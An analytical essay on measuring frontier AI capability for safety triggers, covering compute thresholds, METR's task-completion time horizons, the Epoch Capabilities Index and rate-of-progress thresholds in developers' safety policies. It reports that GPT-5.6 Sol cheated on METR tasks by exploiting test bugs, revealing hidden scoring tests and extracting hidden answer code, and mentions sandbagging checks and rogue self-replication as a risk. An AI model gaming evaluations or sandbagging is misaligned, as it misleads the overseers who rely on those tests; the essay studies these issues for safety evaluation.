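OpenAI released GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-4.5 and probably used less compute to train it, though OpenAI has published neither figure. Ho and colleagues score GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65, a difference equal to about a year of progress at the frontier. A testing schedule based on physical compute would have treated GPT-5 as less advanced than GPT-4.5, even though it is the stronger model.

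GPT-5 alone doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. Developers can get large gains from a new technique while it still uses little compute, and then need much more to continue. GPT-5 is also a weaker objection to using compute thresholds to decide whom a law covers than to using them to schedule tests. It was very likely above the EU's threshold. It is less clear whether it passed California's threshold of 10^26 operations, but California's law already covers any developer that has trained a model above that threshold.

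Effective compute would have reflected the improvement. With Ho and colleagues' average slope, the gap between the two models corresponds to a 28-fold rise, and the slopes of the different families give a range from 16-fold to 106-fold. Even this range assumes that the slopes still apply to models trained heavily with reinforcement learning. But the estimate depends on benchmark results, so nobody could have calculated it before OpenAI trained the model. Adjusting compute for algorithms therefore loses the early notice that made raw compute attractive to lawmakers. Converting a capability score into compute also adds the error in the slope but no new information about the model. The conversion may still be worth making during training, when a company has a loss curve but few meaningful test results. Once a model is finished, basing the trigger on its measured performance is simpler and more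 accurate.

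## Task-completion time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which rates a model by how long the tasks it can complete take skilled people. The paper estimated that o3, then one of OpenAI's best models, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning it could complete tasks of that length about half the time.

The 110-minute horizon describes how hard a task o3 can complete, not how long it can work alone. AI agents, which are models equipped with tools and left to work through many steps, are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also don't make one long task, because a thousand people could share the work. METR's long tasks are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers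 the earlier ones.

### From human timings to a horizon

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR's web page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes how METR times the tasks. METR pays professionals with about five years' relevant experience to attempt a task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

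These task lengths are biased in both directions. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes hard tasks look shorter, since the people who failed might have needed much longer. But participants start each task without prior context, and METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would take. It suggests reading "two hours" as the time a new hire or freelancer would need, because someone who already knew the project would often be quicker.

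METR then tries the model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose the software that gives it tools, and runs the model six times on every task in the main suite. Programs and people check the runs for cheating, and reviewers decide how to score the doubtful ones. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks, much less than a trial with human volunteers.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. METR uses a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

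P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, P(t) is the model's predicted chance of success, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the formula that METR (2026) uses for the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so t = h. At p = 0.8 the bracket equals 1/4.

Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The curve through both points has β = 1 and h = 4 hours, so the model's 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is 4 × 1/4 = 1 hour. A real fit uses every task in the suite, so the curve doesn't pass exactly through any point.

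### A steep trend with wide errors

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds, GPT-4 in March 2023 about 4 minutes, o1 in December 2024 about 40 minutes, and GPT-5 in August 2025 about 3 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR's original paper found that the time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth since 2024. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models measured were much the same. Many people now use a doubling time of four months.

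The individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. In January, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. METR calculates the interval by resampling groups of related tasks, the tasks within them and the model's attempts thousands of times, then taking the spread of the resulting estimates. The top of the interval is 4.3 times the bottom, which is about two doublings. That would be about eight months of progress at four months per doubling, or 15 months at the older pace of seven months per doubling.

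For Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which corresponds to an error of about 15 months. David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The example above helps explain why the interval widened. Suppose the suite contains ten 16-hour tasks. A model that solves two of them has a horizon of four hours. With the same success on one-hour tasks, solving four would give it a horizon of 8.5 hours, solving five 16 hours, and solving six 50 hours. Once a model solves about half of the longest tasks, one or two more successes can multiply the estimate, because the curve crosses 50% at a length beyond METR's longest tasks.

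Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged suite take eight hours or more, and METR has human timings for just five of them. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Errors in these estimates affect every new model's horizon, and running the model more times doesn't reduce them.

In May 2026, METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as having a time horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. This lower bound can show that a model has passed a 12-hour trigger, but not whether it has passed a 24-hour one. A company that had set its trigger at 24 hours would have had no working trigger just when it was likely to need one.

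The choice of statistical model adds a smaller error. Until March 2026, METR's software included an unintended penalty in the fit. Penalties of this type usually favour flatter curves, and for a model that solves most of the suite, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR (2026) reports that removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which equals about six weeks of progress at a four-month doubling time. That is small beside an interval of eight or fifteen months, but a model just above a trigger in February could have fallen below it in March without any change to the model itself.

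*How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, points out that frontier progress in 2025 took place mostly at time horizons between one and four hours, a range in which the original suite had only 14 tasks. In a discussion under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a co-author of the METR paper had explained that the horizon is easy to interpret but needs a lot of data, and that the team made the fewest tasks it could to get acceptable error bars. That was reasonable for a research paper about a six-year trend, but so few tasks are a much weaker basis for a decision about one model, because a company can't average out the errors over dozens of others.

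Some of the noise cancels when comparing two models, because all models face the same tasks. If those tasks happen to suit AI agents, every model's horizon will be too high. METR calculates each model's interval separately, so the intervals don't show that this error is shared. Opus 4.6 was therefore more clearly ahead of Opus 4.5 than their overlapping intervals suggest, though how far ahead is hard to say. The shared error doesn't cancel for a level trigger, which compares one model with a fixed number of hours.

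Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem by reanalyzing 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each multiplication of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, while outside that range it rises about as METR assumed. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold gains. Much of the apparent progress between GPT-4 and o1 was in the 2-to-30-minute range. Later gains seem to have required larger improvements, so underlying ability may have sped up more than the doubling times imply.

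Someone also has to predict when models will reach a trigger, and time horizons have been hard to predict even for people who know them well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes forecasts she made that January, before Opus 4.6 came out. The long-run trend implied a best horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed 24. By early March, Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, and she already felt her forecasts were much too conservative. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, but a company that had timed its preparations by the long-run trend would have had similar reason for alarm.

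### How METR has argued from horizons to risk

METR uses time horizons when it assesses whether a model could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research or through "rogue replication", in which the model escapes and copies itself. In 2025 it judged that GPT-5 posed little such risk and that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to change this, which made the conclusion useful beyond a single release.

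OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, that November. METR estimated its horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, and found that this was on trend. It also found no important change to the model's architecture, training incentives or what it could do in the world. METR concluded that the model was a low-risk increment on GPT-5. The argument holds only if the horizon is well below a dangerous level and the trend continues long enough for METR to test again before a model reaches that level.

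Suppose the danger began at a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 3.9 doublings short of that, which is about 16 months at four months per doubling, or 11 months counting from the upper end of its interval. But in February 2026, three months after that result, METR published an interval for Opus 4.6 that extended to 66 hours. A developer that acted on the upper end of the interval would have had three months of lead time instead of the 11 it expected. Much of that loss was noise, because the suite measures long tasks poorly, but a cautious developer would have had to act anyway.

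METR used AI systems to check GPT-5's reasoning for sandbagging, which helped it decide that the model was probably not holding back. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says both increased its confidence, but warns that the approach will need considerable work as models improve. METR has therefore never treated the time horizon as enough by itself.

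### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In some runs, the model's intermediate submission contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

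A run like this doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. METR's usual rule is to count it as a failure, but METR also tried two other rules.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Error at a 4-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 12 months |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 39 months |
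| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none stated | none stated |

Under the usual rule, Sol was roughly level with Opus 4.6. Counting the cheating as success gave it a horizon of nearly seven working weeks, as calculated in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which made the interval almost useless. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

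The lowest and highest values are 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress, only because the runs were treated differently. With a trigger at 40 hours, the company could have carried on under the first rule but would have had to act under the other two. A framework that uses horizons therefore has to specify its scoring rule in advance. Counting cheating as failure credits only legitimate solutions, but it can understate ability, which is more dangerous for a safety trigger than overstating it. A safer rule would be to also calculate the horizon with cheating counted as success, and run fuller tests if the two results fell on opposite sides of the trigger.

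METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend is a fair reason to expect a new model to be ordinary, but it can't reveal an exceptional one, which is the main purpose of a trigger. The conclusion therefore depended mostly on the benchmark scores, which came from OpenAI, the company under assessment. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, although METR understood the review as a check for confidential material and changed none of its conclusions. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

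### Tidy tasks and messy work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers or cause a catastrophe. His best evidence comes from the original paper. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for judgement about what a good answer is. The tasks also mostly lack three constant features of real work: none involves other agents, few require the model to economise on a limited resource, and very few have consequences for mistakes.

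METR accepts most of this. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work their success dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying only on automatic checks. In a January note for METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors said that many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support. METR also denies that an eight-hour horizon would mean that AI could do everyone's job. But Witkin's conclusion goes too far for the present purpose, because a trigger only has to rise when the hazard rises, and a number measured on artificial tasks might do that even if it doesn't describe ordinary office work.

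Horizons also depend heavily on the subject. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method, with less robust data, to benchmarks in other areas, including self-driving cars and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A horizon measured on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to the same model's horizon in other areas, and a trigger for another hazard would need its own set of tasks, like those researchers have built for cyberattacks.

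Success rates vary widely even within AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update on work inside the company, reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs, 35% when they launched them, and 25% when they wrote code for running finished models. OpenAI also estimates that the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%.

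A rough fit of METR's curve to those figures, treating each range as a single task at its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. It doubled every five months, close to the pace on METR's suite, but the horizons are far shorter than the 16 hours or more that METR had estimated for Mythos Preview by May. In the same fit, the 80% horizon barely grew, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. These 80% estimates are weak because they rest on two points and lie well outside the range those points cover. Still, they suggest that OpenAI's agents became more capable of long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

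Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar criticism using fuller data. He estimates the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to 16 to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates extrapolated from METR's task suite were 41 and 33 times as high, respectively. Some gap was expected, because an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster than the newcomers METR uses for comparison, but Naam's gaps are larger than that and he finds them growing.

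A steady gap would do little harm to a trigger, since a company could set the threshold higher. A growing gap is worse, because a trigger that was right when the company chose it would go off earlier and earlier relative to real research ability. Researchers probably give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate on real tasks even while ability rose, and this could explain part of the growth. METR's suite doesn't have this problem because its tasks are fixed. Naam's evidence is strong against reading METR's hours as hours of real research, but less decisive about how fast ability is growing.

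The choice between 50% and 80% also depends on the hazard. METR reports very similar trends at both rates on its own suite, but the 80% horizons are much shorter, and Mythos Preview's was about 4 hours. A company that wants to hand its research over to agents needs them to fail rarely, so 80% is more relevant to that hazard, and even 80% may be too low. An attacker who can retry after a failure needs much less reliability. For example, METR first put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. Someone able to retry and recognise success could therefore complete about two-thirds of those tasks rather than half. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would need many more very short tasks and which a single broken task could easily distort.

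METR has since tried to make its tests longer and messier. In November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Longer tasks raise the measure's upper limit, but few companies can afford to pay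 several experts for weeks to time each one, so results in the new range will probably depend even more on estimated task lengths.

Another METR measure avoids the pass mark. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement for the same money. The agent is cheaper below that budget and more expensive above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made very fast. Each could spend up to $10,000 a run. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for every 1% of extra speed, and the models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, but the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise. This kind of measure can't saturate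 the way a suite of tasks does, because there is usually some further improvement to make. But the estimate of human cost is based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates, and one project is far too little to base a trigger on.

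## Composite capability indices

A time horizon depends on a single suite of tasks, and its error grows sharply once models can do most of them. A composite index combines many benchmarks, so it depends less on any one. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, from primary-school arithmetic to exploiting software flaws, and the index covers 264 models. METR's time horizons are one of the 59, so the two measures are no longer fully independent.

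Most combinations of model and benchmark have no score. Models from 2023 have seldom taken tests written in 2026, and there is little point in giving a new model tests that older ones have already solved. When Ho and colleagues developed the method behind the index, they had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A plain average of the available scores would mislead, because a model that had taken only easy tests could rank above a better model that had taken hard ones.

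### Item response theory

Examiners face the same problem when students sit different papers. Item response theory solves it by estimating the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Ho and colleagues treat each benchmark as a question that a model can get partly right:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), with σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α_b describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and the function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. METR's curve has the same form, with the logarithm of a task's length as the difficulty. But METR bases difficulty on how long tasks take humans, while the index infers it from AI models' scores.

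Suppose model A has taken an easy and a medium benchmark, and model B has taken the medium one and a hard one. For simplicity, every slope is 1 and the medium benchmark's difficulty is 0. The odds of a right answer (right answers per wrong one) are then e^(C − D).

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| Model B | not taken | 75% | 20% | 1.1 |
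| Difficulty | −1.4 | 0 | 2.5 | |

On the medium benchmark, A's odds are 1 to 1, so its capability is 0. B's odds are 3 to 1, so its capability is ln 3, or 1.1. A scores 80% on the easy benchmark, which is odds of 4 to 1, so that benchmark's difficulty is −ln 4, or −1.4. B scores 20% on the hard one, which is odds of 1 to 4, so its difficulty is ln 3 + ln 4, or 2.5. The fit also predicts that B's odds on the easy benchmark, where its result is missing, should be 3 × 4 = 12 to 1, a score of about 92%. A's missing result on the hard one should be odds of 1 to 12, or about 8%.

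The comparison between A and B depends entirely on the medium benchmark. If B had scored 80% there, its capability would be 1.4, and the estimated difficulty of the hard benchmark would rise with it. If the medium benchmark's slope were 2, the same two scores would imply a gap of only 0.55. The example had to assume the slopes because four scores can't determine them as well. The real data has several times as many scores as unknowns, and no set of values fits every score exactly, so software searches for the best overall fit.

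Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which estimates a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. For each model, Epoch AI reports the average of the range and a 90% interval. Before fitting, it rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and it corrects for known mistakes in benchmarks. The correction for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was large because about two-fifths of the problems in the first version contained errors. If a model has several results on the same benchmark from different settings, Epoch AI uses the best one.

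Ho and colleagues found that a single number per model explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The prediction errors differed by developer. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one about recognising places in images, while Google's models did the reverse. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate versions of the index for particular fields, including mathematics and cybersecurity. The cyber version uses benchmarks that the general index leaves out, so it is closer to a direct test than to a general measure.

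### Nearly solved benchmarks

A benchmark gradually becomes less informative as scores approach 100%. In Epoch AI's model, the rate at which a score rises with capability is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the expected score. This product is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.029 at 97%, so the same small gain in capability raises a score of 97% about one ninth as much as a score of 50%. Random variation in the scores also shrinks, to about a third of its size at 50%, so a benchmark at 97% measures capability about one third as precisely. Matching the precision of one benchmark at 50% would take about nine benchmarks at 97%.

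Two of Epoch AI's benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model's score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 points of the index. WeirdML, which poses unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the same rise takes about 35 points. ARC-AGI was therefore better at distinguishing between models around 145. But a model at 162, the level of the best models in mid-2026, should score 97% on ARC-AGI, and another point on the index would add only 0.6 percentage points. The same model should score about 79% on WeirdML, where another point on the index would add 1.3 percentage points.

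Benchmark designers have to trade precision against range. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that 1,000 questions of equal difficulty measure ability precisely within a narrow range, while 1,000 questions of mixed difficulty cover a wide range with few questions at each level. Benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI.

Ho and colleagues think the index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model has yet done well on them and the scores sit on the flat bottom of the curve. The index is therefore least reliable for the best models, which are the ones a safety trigger applies to. Most of the old tests are too easy for them, and the difficulty of the new ones is not well known.

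### Anthropic's version

Anthropic ran into this problem when it built its own version, the AECI, which it first reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It used Epoch AI's software and combined Epoch's public results with its own data. The combined data covers about 300 models, mostly from the public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks appear in both sets of data, and these serve the same role as the medium benchmark in the example. Anthropic warns that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, so a trigger set at 160 would mean something different on each scale.

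To estimate the error, Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. This range shows how much a model's score depends on a handful of tests, but it probably understates the error because any two subsets share most of their benchmarks, which makes the refits similar. For a simple average, results from random 80% subsets vary only half as much as results from new, full-size sets of benchmarks would. The index isn't a simple average, but the same logic should roughly apply, so the error bars might need to be about twice as wide. Anthropic does not describe making such a correction.

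Refitting on random subsets also can't reveal a bias shared by the whole collection. If most of the internal benchmarks test coding, most of those in nearly every random subset will too. Anthropic is most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Most of the benchmarks were also below the model's level, which widened its error bars further.

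Anthropic built the AECI to see whether its progress was speeding up. Outsiders can apply the method to public scores, but they can't reproduce the AECI itself without Anthropic's internal results, so a regulator could not use it for screening.

### Error in months

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's best model, a score of 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. The index was rising by about 15 points a year, so the interval's 6.8-point width represented about five and a half months of progress. Epoch AI later narrowed the interval to between 151.28 and 155.05, or about three months at its newer estimate of 14 points a year, but newer models again have wide intervals.

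| Model | Released | Score | 90% interval | Error in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 5.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 5.5 |

GPT-5.1's interval is narrow partly because of how the scale is defined. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two scores have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval reflects uncertainty about its position relative to them. GPT-5.1 is close to GPT-5 in ability, so its position is easy to estimate. Claude Fable 5, by contrast, is more than 12 points above GPT-5.

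Even the wide intervals compare well with those of the other general measures. Opus 4.6 has an error of about 15 months on METR's time horizon and less than three months on the index. METR reports 95% intervals and Epoch AI reports 90% intervals, but that accounts for only about half a month of the difference. The index is precise because it combines many varied benchmarks. Its interval doesn't include error from choosing the benchmarks badly, though, or from assuming that one number can describe a model.

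### A trigger at a fixed score

Suppose a company had promised to run a full round of direct tests once any model reached 160 on the ECI. In Epoch AI's later edition, the first model whose interval reaches 160 is GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March 2026. The first with a score above 160 is GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April. No model released by the end of July has an interval entirely above 160. The tests would therefore have been due in March, in April or not before August, depending on whether the promise referred to the upper end of the interval, the score itself or the lower end. The upper end is the sensible choice for scheduling tests, because an error would mean testing seven weeks early.

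This exercise uses scores that Epoch AI calculated afterwards, but a company would have had to act on the scores available at the time, which can differ. Epoch AI explains that it fits all the data jointly, so a model's score may shift slightly even if its own results stay the same. The December 2025 edition put GPT-5.2 at 152.0 and Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, while a later edition reversed their order, with GPT-5.2 at 153.3 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1. A trigger at 153 would have applied only to Gemini 3 Pro under the December scores, but to both models under the later ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, gained 2.5 points between the editions, long after its release, which is equivalent to about two months of progress.

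The collection of benchmarks has also grown. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the announcement on LessWrong, counted "nearly 40" of them, Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41, and the current list has 59. New benchmarks can change the estimated gap between the two anchors, which rescales every other score because the anchors stay fixed at 130 and 150. If the raw gap were 10% larger, for example, Claude Fable 5's lead over GPT-5 would shrink from 12.5 points to 11.3. This rescaling especially affects a high trigger, which lies far beyond both anchors. Epoch AI also says it may revisit the anchors.

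An index that simply averages test scores is more vulnerable to changes in its tests, because replacing easy tests with hard ones lowers a model's score. For example, if an index averages ten tests equally, replacing one on which a model scores 95% with one on which it scores 15% lowers the model's index score by 8 points, though the model is no less capable. A company whose model was a few points above a trigger could then escape its obligations because of an update intended to keep the index useful.

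Item response theory partly protects the ECI from such drops, because a low score on a new test raises the test's estimated difficulty and need not lower the model's estimated capability. This protection depends on how much the sets of models that take each test overlap. If only the models whose capability is in question take a new test, there is little basis for telling whether the test is hard or the models are weak.

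### What a rule would have to fix

A framework or law that refers to an index level would have to name a version of the index, meaning the list of benchmarks, the software for the fit and the settings for testing models. It would also need frozen reference models, which someone would have to keep available after their developers retired them so that the models could be run on later tests.

The benchmarks in a fixed version of the index will saturate within a few years, so the rule needs a procedure for moving to the next version. The simplest is to score the reference models on both versions. Suppose they score 150 and 160 on the old version and 148 and 163 on the new one. Each old point then corresponds to 1.5 new ones, and a trigger at 165 becomes 163 + 1.5 × 5 = 170.5. A careful rule would use more than two models, to check whether the relationship is linear. Even then, the conversion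 will usually have to extrapolate, because a trigger set in advance usually lies above the scores of all existing models.

Another method keeps the old benchmarks' difficulties and slopes at their first estimates and fits only those of the new benchmarks. Past models' scores then don't change, but the errors in the first estimates also remain. If Ho and colleagues are right that the newest benchmarks look harder than they are, a model that later solved them would score too high and set off the trigger early, which is better for a safety rule than setting it off late.

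Revisions to an index can also move a model back below a trigger. A rule could keep an obligation in force until direct tests show that it is unnecessary. The company would then have no reason to wait for a favourable new edition, and nobody would have to argue over a difference of a tenth of a point. The rule would also have to cover models with too few results to be scored. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, so a new model that has saturated most old tests and fails most new ones might not qualify. A company could reasonably treat such a model as above the trigger.

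### The missing unit

Unlike a kilogram or an hour, a point on the ECI has no meaning outside the index. Ho and colleagues show that their formula fits the data equally well if one adds the same constant to every capability and difficulty, or multiplies them all by a constant and divides the slopes by it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 originally scored 1.81 and 2.65, which were then rescaled to 130 and 150. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean that a model is 15% more capable than one at 130, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C.

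Epoch AI claims that the index, like temperature, has equal steps, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The objection is that this equality comes from the formula. On every benchmark, the logistic curve makes the step from a score of 50% to 75% as large as the step from 75% to 90%. Another S-shaped curve might fit the data about as well but make those steps unequal. IQ tests have the same weakness, because nothing outside the test shows that the step from 85 to 100 is as large as the one from 130 to 145.

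Capability scores could be converted into a unit from another measure, such as METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability scores to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models for which METR had published one, and checked it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the horizon. But this conversion brings in the time horizon's much larger errors, and Fithian found that equal ratios of human working time aren't equal steps of difficulty for AI either.

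I think the objection is correct about the scale but matters much less for triggers than it first appears. A level trigger depends only on how models rank. If the scale is stretched in any way that preserves the ranking, and the trigger moves with it, the same models will be above it as before. A rule could even avoid numbers and refer to any model at least as capable as GPT-5.5 Pro. The error in months also stays the same, because stretching part of the scale widens the interval and speeds up the measured growth by the same factor.

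Lead time also depends on how fast the index rises. If a company expected a hazard at about 167 points and set its trigger at 160, the recent trend of 14 points a year would give it six months' warning. This estimate assumes that the trend will continue, but not that every point represents the same amount of ability. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Models without such reasoning advanced by only 6 points a year. At that pace, the same seven points would have given 14 months' warning.

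While the trend lasts, a score can be converted into the date when the frontier reached it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157.3, a level the frontier had passed in early March. It was therefore about four months behind the best models, which is easier to act on than a gap of about five points.

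## Thresholds on the rate of progress

Because an index gives each model a score, a company can also use it to measure how fast its models are improving. This rate matters most for the automation of AI research, because AI systems could help build their successors faster than people can respond. A direct test can show that a model is good at research tasks, but not that the company's overall progress has sped up. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore written thresholds that depend on the rate of progress.

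### Three written thresholds

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the three thresholds side by side. Google DeepMind's is the vaguest. A model reaches it if the company has used the model to speed up AI development, resulting in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". This wording comes from the September 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework. Version 3.1, from April 2026, still has capability levels for machine-learning research but merges them with the rules on misalignment. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it continues to rely on internal judgement.

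A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement by causing a "generational model improvement", such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The faster pace must last "for several months". A model that outperforms human research scientists would also qualify, whatever the pace. The threshold dates from April 2025. OpenAI was still applying the framework that contains it in August 2026, when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited rapid progress in the company's internal research as one reason to strengthen its safeguards.

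In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. In April, Anthropic replaced this with a threshold that could be met in either of two ways: its models could substitute for its entire research staff at competitive cost, or automation had dramatically accelerated progress, for example by doubling its pace.

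Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) keeps both alternatives but makes the second stricter. The second now requires the rate of progress to be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three model generations. Automation must also plausibly have caused much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

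If a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic must have outsiders review any risk report on it that contains significant redactions. If Anthropic is also clearly ahead of its competitors, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

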